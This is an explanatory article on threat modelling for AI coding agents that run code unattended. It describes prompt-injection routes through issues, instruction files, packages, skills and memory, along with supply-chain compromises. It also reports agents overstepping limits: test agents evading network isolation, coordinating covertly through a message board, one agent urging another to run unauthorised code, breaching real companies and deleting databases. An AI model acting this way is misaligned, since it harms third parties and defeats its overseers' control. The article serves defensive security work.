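# Threat modelling for AI agents that write and run code without step-by-step approval

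## What is a threat model, and what changes when an AI agent runs its own code?

Threat modelling means systematically working out what could go wrong with a system and what its makers will do about it. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the makers want to protect, the threats to it, the boundaries those threats could cross, and the defences against them. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work from about 1999, and threat modelling is now a common part of designing secure software.

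An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal. A coding agent writes programs, runs them, reads the results and tries again. Many coding agents now do this without a person approving each step, which removes a check that older threat models relied on.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains and defends their wording. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers with a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. People often change this question to "What are we building?". Shostack objects that this wording pushes a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when it should look at the part it is changing now. This matters in practice for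 agents because a team that connects one new tool to an existing agent has something new to model that day.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" It is deliberately loose so that people without a security vocabulary can answer it. The team then asks "What are we going to do about it?" and can respond by reducing a risk, removing its cause, accepting it or passing it to someone else. Deciding not to build a feature is a legitimate answer. The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, uses "good enough" in place of "good". Shostack agrees that this helps beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run, when a team can see whether incidents and rework have fallen.

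Finding out what can go wrong requires a list of assets, the things worth protecting, such as source code, customer data, access tokens and the computers themselves. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), one of the founding papers of computer security, sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use to people entitled to it. The paper also warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, a description that fits a misdirected agent fairly well.

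Adversaries are whoever might cause the harm. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies of AI-assisted programming, list five classes:

- outsiders who can only place text where the agent will read it
- insiders who misuse their access, or whose accounts someone else has taken over
- whoever controls an outside tool or service that the agent uses
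- attackers on the supply chain of models, plugins and software packages
- the agent itself, once someone has manipulated it or when its own decisions are unreliable

Threat models differ on whether the agent counts as an adversary. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) assumes the agent is "benign but fallible" and attributes the problem to people giving it more access than it needs. Limiting access helps under either view. The choice matters more for monitoring, because a team that treats the agent as a possible adversary will not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

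A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. Jha and colleagues draw five around a coding agent: between the person and the agent, the agent and the model, the agent and its tools, the developer's machine and the cloud, and the agent and external packages and plugins. One task can cross several. Bad data that crosses one boundary often reaches the next, where the receiving component accepts it as valid.

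### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent never runs anything. It takes in text and produces text. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, make the point that a model "using a tool" only proposes a call and cannot execute it. Execution falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and enforces settings. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

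1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, for example a request to run a command that prints a file.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness executes it.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt as new text and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
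5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Any safeguard that does not depend on the model's good behaviour has to act after the model proposes a call and before the call runs, either in the harness or in the operating system beneath it. Whatever a command prints, including text a stranger wrote, becomes part of the prompt from which the model produces its next command. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). These labels indicate how much weight the model should give each item, but they do not stop it from following the wrong one.

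The tools in the list differ widely in how much they let an agent do. Bolin's sample configuration includes a weather tool that accepts a latitude and a longitude, and a threat modeller can write down everything an agent could do with it in a line or two. The same configuration includes a shell tool, which accepts a command and runs it. The agent can use the shell to start any program that its account may run. Those programs usually include compilers and interpreters, so the agent can also write new programs and run them.

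Restricting an agent to one programming language limits it less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier code interpreter runs only Python, while the shell can also run Go or Java programs or start a web server. But a Python program can itself read files, open network connections and launch other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's own coding agent, therefore treats a rule that permits any Python command as "essentially equivalent in practice" to one that permits any shell command.

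An agent that runs code can do more than its list of tools shows. It can do anything that the machine's programs, or any program it can write or download, can do with the permissions of its account. The sandbox, an enforced limit on which files and network addresses running code can reach, may not cover every tool the agent uses. In Codex, Bolin notes, it applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, which a diagram with a single box marked "agent" would not show.

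### Privilege, authority and instructions hidden in text

Much of the vocabulary for these problems is decades older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of the principle of least privilege is that a program or user should hold only the privileges its job requires. They argued for this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when no one is malicious. For example, if an agent that corrects spelling in a folder of documentation also holds a token that can deploy the company's website, a mistake during a spelling task can take the website down.

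Ambient authority is access that a program has because of where it runs. If a developer starts an agent in a terminal already logged in to a cloud service, every command the agent runs can use that login, though nobody decided to grant it. Goel lists what agents inherit this way, including passwords and keys in environment variables (settings that any program in the session can read), network access, and the power to change shared files and databases. In a small experiment with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1, Goel left secrets in the environment, and the unprotected agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. Ten runs on a model that is now old can't establish a rate for current products, but they give reason to doubt that an agent will leave such access alone.

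A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

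Hardy could not fault the code that wrote the output. It was correct when written and became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the system, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. An AI agent can easily end up in the same position. For example, a stranger who has no access to a private file opens a public bug report asking for its contents, and an agent that can both read the file and answer the report supplies them.

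That stranger used prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an agent opens a source file to make a repair, finds a comment instructing any AI that reads it to delete the project, and does so. Such text is harder to screen for in software projects than elsewhere because, as Jha and colleagues point out, legitimate documentation is also full of instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. Injected text matters to the threat model because it lets an outsider direct the deputy, whose access limits how much damage the outsider can do.

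### Three assumptions that stop holding

The threat model for an ordinary application is based on the assumption that its behaviour is fixed. An analyst can read the code of a payroll program and list what it does, and the list stays true until someone changes the code. Hardy could trace the Tymshare accident to one permission for the same reason. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so the same task can produce different actions. In another of Goel's scenarios, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent behaved unsafely in four of ten runs by using the more powerful shell. Because nobody can list an agent's behaviour in advance, its threat model has to describe the limits on that behaviour.

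Ordinary applications also keep instructions apart from data. When a web form asks for a name or a date, the program checks that it has received one. If an attacker gets input to run as code, engineers fix it as a defect. Jha and colleagues write that in a coding agent, the developer's requests, the retrieved files and the output of tools all enter one sequence "with no enforced separation between instructions and data". They list reliably separating trusted instructions from untrusted text in coding work as an open research problem. Until someone solves this problem, a cautious team will assume that any text the agent reads can influence what it does.

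The third assumption is that a person starts each sensitive action. Access controls check whether an account may do something, and a request from the account is normally evidence that its owner wants it done. Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of such permissions a "principal" and described it as the unit of accountability. When an agent works under a developer's account, the logs attach the developer's name to commands that the developer may never have seen. A genuine account and a valid permission are then only weak evidence of what the developer intended.

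### From approving every step to approving none

How far that last assumption fails depends on how people set the agent up. With per-action approval, a person must approve each command or edit before it takes effect. At the other extreme, the agent needs no approval. Jha and colleagues divide this range into six levels by what a person still approves.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves |
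|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggests the next words or lines of code | Every suggestion |
| L1 | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| L2 | Proposes edits across several files | Each set of changes |
| L3 | Runs commands, tests and package installs | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result, such as a pull request |
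| L5 | Starts maintenance tasks by itself | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

At L3 and above, a flaw can affect a real machine because the agent acts instead of only proposing actions. At L4 and above, the flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The levels describe how an agent is used, so one team can use a product at L2 while another uses the same product at L4.

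Use moved towards the lower rows of the table during 2026. In February, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users auto-approved every action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many had probably changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising. Long unattended stretches were rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th percentile had nearly doubled in three months to more than 45 minutes.

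By August, Anthropic was changing the default. On most of its plans, an automated check now replaces the user's approval, partly because users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses these prompts. Among active command-line users, 5 per cent had allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. Anthropic published these figures to justify a product decision, and they cover only one product, but most of them count settings, which leaves less room for interpretation than a safety score would.

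Companies also run agents unattended in production. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro has agents work on research overnight and hand over finished pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before merging) in the morning. The payments company Stripe runs L4 at scale with its own "fully unattended" agents. Stripe's *Minions* reports over a thousand merged pull requests a week, a figure Stripe later raised to 1,300, all reviewed by a person and containing no human-written code. There is less evidence for L5. *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (Smith, 2026) describes a prototype from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that is always on, responds to events in a project and can begin a bug fix without a prompt.

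Stripe's arrangement depends on review at the end, and the evidence on whether such review is holding up elsewhere is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among public GitHub projects that accept pull requests from agents, the share merging all such requests without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), however, found that human review in open-source AI research projects tended to fall as signs of automation rose.

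Both can be true. The first figure counts projects, so a small one weighs as much as a large one, and a project leaves the no-review group as soon as someone reviews a single pull request from an agent. The AI research figures pool pull requests, so the busiest projects can dominate, and the decline was smaller when the researchers followed a constant set of active projects. But even a careful reviewer sees an L4 agent's pull request only after the agent has run its commands, and the proposed change might not show which files the agent read or which addresses it contacted.

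## How can outsiders turn the agent against its owner?

Agents routinely fetch text and code from elsewhere, so an outsider can misuse one by leaving something harmful where the agent will pick it up, and rarely has to break into the machine it runs on. For example, an agent might start whenever a software build fails. It reads the logs and any related issues, edits the repository, installs packages, runs the tests and opens a pull request, and no person is involved until someone decides whether to merge. An outsider could reach this agent, or a version with a few more features, by six routes.

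| Route | What enters | Boundary it crosses | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, web pages and logs | A stranger's text, which joins the prompt | Between the agent and the model | The agent uses its access on the stranger's behalf |
| Instruction files in the repository | Text that the harness loads as standing guidance | Between the agent and the model | Every session on the project starts with the attacker's guidance |
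| Packages | Code, including scripts that run during installation | Between the agent and external packages | The code runs with the agent's files, network access and credentials |
| Plug-ins, skills and tool servers | New tools, their descriptions and their results | Between the agent and its tools | Stolen tokens, false results, hidden actions |
| Stored memory | Notes from an earlier session | Between one session and the next | The attack outlives the task that let it in |
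| Other agents | Messages and finished work | Between one agent and another | One compromised agent misdirects the rest |

Jha and colleagues draw five boundaries but do not single out those between sessions or between agents. A team that starts from their diagram has to add a boundary between sessions if its agents keep notes, and one between agents if they work in groups.

### Text that the agent reads

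Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project. In one attack that Jha and colleagues describe, a malicious issue led an agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public pull request. The agent had permission to do both. In June 2026, researchers at Tenet Security described "agentjacking" attacks that could trick coding agents into running code chosen by an outsider (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

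Harmful text can also come from a supplier the user trusts. In early December 2026 a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage rented computers, was returning error responses containing instructions for AI agents. The responses asked for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice, called it a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no sign that any agent sent the data. The developer had found that the connection used a valid certificate, which proves who sent a response but not that its instructions are safe to follow.

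Instruction files give attackers a more direct way in than issues do, because the agent already treats the text in them as instructions. Many harnesses load a project's instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, for every session, and developers often copy such files from one repository to another. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, advise teams to vet these files as they would the libraries they depend on. An instruction file can also arrive separately from a project. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described one that turned up in a Downloads folder and was written to make Codex install a malicious package, as the anoni.net community reports in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

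Configuration files can be worse, because software may act on them without a model interpreting them first. The Amazon Web Services bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. If a user opened a malicious project and marked it as trusted, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically, without the user approving each one.

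This problem is more serious in a build pipeline, where the example agent works. Jha and colleagues cite research showing that instructions planted in configuration files can run with the same trust as the pipeline's operator. Pipelines often protect against hostile text in fields that strangers can fill in, such as an issue's title, but these protections did not cover the configuration files. The cited researchers found the weakness in production workflows.

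### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they will follow them wherever they come from. An attack that plants instructions in the data is called prompt injection. Willison named it after SQL injection, in which a database treats text from a web form as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

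Legitimate documentation in a software project is full of commands, so the text alone may not be enough to determine whether the agent should run one. That depends on who wrote the command and what the developer wanted, and a filter that examines only the text has neither piece of information.

Defences that retrain the model or screen its input can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones with certainty. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

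Newer models are much harder to fool with existing attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code in July 2026. With an automated check on the agent's actions switched on, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Without the check, fewer than one in a thousand succeeded. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the newer models weren't tested against an attacker who was adapting to them.

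By late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the same check. He said it worked 80 per cent of the time, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A team can reasonably expect fewer successful injections than in 2025, but it still has to plan for someone who studies its particular setup and keeps trying.

Willison asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's result before Rehberger's attack appeared. A comment collected in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* expresses doubt that any version of the check could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions look ordinary.

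### Packages, skills and plug-ins

A malicious package can do damage even if it contains no instructions aimed at the model. Package managers, the programs that download and install shared code, often let a package run a script during installation. The script can use whatever files, network access and credentials the agent has, and it runs before anyone has tested the new code. When the example agent is repairing a build, installing the package looks like a routine step.

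The agent may also choose the wrong package by itself. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and they tend to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register one of those names. Jha and colleagues cite a study that found invented packages in at least 5.2 per cent of recommendations from commercial models and 21.7 per cent from open-source ones, with more than 200,000 different invented names. The study tested older models, and current ones probably invent fewer. Jha and colleagues know of no study that measures how often an invented name leads to an attacker's code running on someone's machine. An agent at level L3 or above can install the package without a developer choosing to do so, which removes one obstacle for the attacker.

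Skills are reusable bundles of instructions, and often scripts, that teach an agent to do a particular kind of task. People share them through marketplaces. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign called ClawHavoc that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and saved browser passwords.

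Well-meaning developers can also write tools that put the agent's owner at risk. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of a popular open-source agent, cites an audit that found security weaknesses in about 26 per cent of tools contributed by the community. One common mistake is to print a password or key while debugging. In an ordinary program the secret might end up in a log file, but in an agent it becomes part of the prompt, where injected text can direct the agent to pass it on.

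A tool server gives an agent access to an outside service, such as a database or an issue tracker. The server's tool descriptions and results both enter the agent's prompt. Jha and colleagues warn that a malicious server can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, or report success while hiding a destructive action. A developer who sees only the agent's summary may not find out until the work is complete.

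Reviewing a plug-in helps only if the agent runs the reviewed version. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces lock each plug-in to a reviewed version, but the four agents never checked that the code they fetched matched it, according to Trent (2026) in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. An attacker could use the flaw to run code without the user clicking on anything.

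### Memory and messages from other agents

Many agents save notes for later sessions. Deng and colleagues planted a made-up policy in OpenClaw's memory, which led the agent to refuse harmless requests in later sessions. The example agent would be vulnerable to a similar attack if it kept notes on past repairs. A false note that a security test is unreliable could lead it to ignore that test for weeks, and a reviewer would have little reason to connect this with an issue closed long ago.

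Poisoned material can cause harm without containing an instruction. Jha and colleagues point out that a believable but insecure code example is enough if an agent later retrieves and copies it. In one experiment they cite, five crafted texts per question in a collection of millions controlled the answer almost every time. Insecure code copied this way looks like an ordinary programming mistake, so a team may fix it and leave the poisoned example in place. Defences for memory mostly filter notes when an agent writes them, and Jha and colleagues found none that re-examine notes afterwards.

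Some systems divide work between several agents, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. Each agent usually accepts the messages the others send. Researchers have shown that injected instructions can spread through these messages, and that agents can get stuck delegating tasks to one another until they exhaust the available computing power. Checking each agent separately may miss the spread, because one agent can restate a malicious instruction as an ordinary task for the next. An AI reviewer isn't a dependable final check either. In another study that Jha and colleagues cite, misleading pull request descriptions led AI security reviewers to approve changes that undid earlier security work.

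### From injection to theft or sabotage

An agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction cannot necessarily do much with it. For theft, Willison identifies three conditions, which together form the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out that the attacker can receive

Each condition is an ordinary feature of a useful agent, and people often combine them without noticing, by connecting one more tool. The example agent meets all three because it can read a private repository, reads issues and logs, and can contact package registries and open pull requests. Stolen data can leave through channels that don't look like messages, such as a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link for someone to click.

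Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft, whatever the model does. Willison thinks cutting off outward communication usually reduces usefulness the least, and vendors have mostly fixed reported flaws that way. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outward requests that could carry data to an attacker. It uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement of each case. As Willison notes, OpenAI says injected text can still get in and affect ChatGPT's answers.

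The lethal trifecta covers only the release of information, not its modification or the denial of its use. Those remaining risks matter more for an agent that runs code. Sabotage requires hostile text and the ability to change something, and a shell lets the agent change a lot. The agent could delete files, weaken a configuration or use up the machine's resources, and the attacker would not need to receive anything back. It could also add a hidden weakness to the program it is repairing, which would then leave through the approved route, in a pull request that a person merges.

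### Three compromises and the assumptions that failed

Attackers have already used several of these routes against real products. A central factor in each of the following cases was a credential that gave too much access or was kept where an attacker could reach it.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a token with inappropriate access, which let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

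The prompt injected into Amazon Q directed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Because the aim was sabotage, the attack needed no channel back to the attacker, who claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", as CyberInsider reports. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Amazon's process had treated anything in the repository as fit to release. Training the model to distrust outside text might not have helped, because this prompt came inside the vendor's own product.

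The Nx compromise caused harm. Nx is a tool for building software, and developers were downloading it more than 4.6 million times a week when attackers published malicious versions on 26 August 2025, according to CyberInsider. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains that a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows exposed a token for publishing to npm, a public registry of packages. The attackers published directly to npm and did not change the source repository, so a developer who carefully read the source would have found nothing wrong.

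A script that ran when users installed a published package collected tokens, keys and wallet files and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own accounts. It also directed AI coding tools already on the machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for secrets. In a second wave, someone used leaked tokens to make private repositories public. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Wiz counted more than 190 affected users and organisations and more than 3,000 repositories, but could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible. Users had assumed that the published package matched the public source, and they had left agents on their machines that any program running under their account could start and direct.

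Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a company called Fireworks AI to train and run models. In the 2026 case, attackers obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key gave access to records of past agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and that some still contained working credentials. The attackers used those credentials to get into more Cursor systems. They then used a stolen marketplace credential to offer a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, which tried to give them lasting remote access to users' computers.

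The extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October. It affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*, and Anthropic had no part in making the malicious version. Those users had assumed that an extension under Anthropic's name came from Anthropic. Cursor's own mistake is easier to repeat. A record of an agent's session contains whatever the agent read, including any passwords, so the record needs the same protection as the passwords. A threat model that stops when the agent finishes its task would omit these records.

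### Users with legitimate access

Some people who can misdirect an agent are authorised to use it. An employee who can add documents to a shared index can influence the answers that colleagues' agents give, and those colleagues may never see the planted text. Deng and colleagues also consider a malicious customer of a shared system who tries to access another customer's stored memory or run commands outside their allotted space. Defences against outside text do little to stop these people, because their requests arrive through authorised channels.

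A well-meaning but careless user can do similar damage. A developer in a hurry might tell an agent to make a failing build pass, and the agent might comply by switching off the tests or removing a security scan. At level L4, the agent may apply the change to shared systems, where a shortcut meant to be temporary can become a lasting weakness. Jha and colleagues found that the frequency of such requests in real projects is largely unmeasured.

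There is better evidence on how often users loosen the controls themselves. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw also lets users turn off the sandbox and the check on plug-in signatures, and either choice helps a later attacker.

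## How can the agent cause harm that nobody asked for?

An agent can do serious damage even when no attacker has reached it and its user has asked for something sensible. Sometimes it makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong database. At other times it works around a limit that should have stopped it, in order to finish the task. While repairing a build, the example agent might free up disk space by clearing a folder that other projects rely on. Or it might lack permission to download a package and use a colleague's password it found in a log.

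### Mistakes with ordinary access

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted an application's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a similar accident inside Anthropic. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model used a method that also took down every similar evaluation on the server, including those of other users.

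In both cases the agent could already reach far more than the task required, and only an instruction protected the rest. Neither a freeze nor a warning removes access, so a threat model should record, for each permission, the worst honest mistake an agent could make with it and whether the team could undo the result. The researchers at Anthropic could presumably rerun their evaluations at some cost, but a team that deletes a database without a backup may lose it permanently.

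The system card calls this behaviour "recklessness", a loose term for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety limits. The term implies nothing about the model's reasoning, which is sensible because an operator often can't tell whether an agent misunderstood a warning or disregarded it.

### Instructed and uninstructed actions

US agencies now have a name for the wider problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute and two security agencies, defines an "SI control incident". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the name federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. An event qualifies if it meets three conditions:

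- One or more agents take a significant action that neither the operator nor any adversary directed.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure, whether the operator stated it or only implied it.
- The operator imposed that measure to set the scope of the task or to keep people in oversight.

A control incident does not require harm to anyone outside the organisation. If an agent follows a prompt injection, or someone has deliberately trained the model to misbehave, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They define a near-miss as a case where no control incident occurred but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

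An injection needs an attacker, so a team can reduce the risk by, for example, not letting issues opened by strangers start the agent. That doesn't prevent uninstructed actions, which often begin when an agent cannot finish its task within its limits. In a build pipeline, an expired login or a package withdrawn from its registry could block the agent on any working day. The threat model needs an entry for blocked tasks that specifies how the agent should stop and report the problem.

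The assets at risk also differ, because an attacker usually wants something worth stealing or destroying, while an agent goes after whatever would help it finish its task. That could be a shared password, the code that grades its work or a stranger's server. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or information is the target. A team that models only threats to its own company can easily overlook the people its agent might harm.

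When an agent takes an action that nobody asked for, the cause may lie in the model, so other copies of the agent may do the same thing when they meet the same obstacle. After a prompt injection, by contrast, engineers can remove the planted text and close the route it took.

People may not know at first which kind of incident they are dealing with. The definition also assumes that the operator has set some limits. A team that has never written down what its agent is allowed to do will find it hard to say whether an action broke a rule.

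### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-known control incident of 2026 happened in July, before the definition existed. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

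OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. Each run had its own sandbox, separate from the company's internal systems and the public internet, and most agents were supposed to work alone. But many tasks required software packages, so OpenAI let the agents get them through an internal service instead of connecting directly to public registries.

The isolation therefore depended on that service, which had its own internet connection and weaknesses that were unknown at the time. Many agents shared it, often with the same credentials. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet.

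According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

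OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the evaluation but advise that the run need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI takes the package service offline and begins repairs. Cybersecurity tests resume two days later.
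- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It makes the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

The alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet and more than nine weeks after the first message. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. Under the October definition, the activity in May would probably already have counted as a control incident. A written rule to stop any run in which agents got around their network limits would have given the staff on call in June a reason to act.

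The agents were trying to pass their tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the correct answer but had concluded, from public material about the test, that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort to satisfy one could not have raised their scores.

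Some agents recognised that they might be acting without authorisation. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused before running unauthorised code, and a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This was still uninstructed by the agencies' definition, because neither OpenAI nor an adversary had directed it, although another agent had. Threat models for groups of agents should include such pressure from agents that no one has compromised.

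Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That fits OpenAI's account of the motive, but the agents still got into production systems.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote an independent 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody acted on them.

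### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude could attack.

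In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic's September assessment covers all four:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
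- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outsider's machine.

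In the Opus 4.6 case, a working way to quit might have prevented the harm. OpenAI's agents also kept working on tasks they were unlikely to solve. A "give up" command can serve as a safety control, though developers tend to think of it as a convenience, and a team should test it as it would any other safety control.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Claude had described the internet as a simulation, and its instructions supported that belief. By September Anthropic had decided that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It now saw recklessness in the models, as well as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

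The new diagnosis was based partly on resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence alone were much more likely to recognise a real system.

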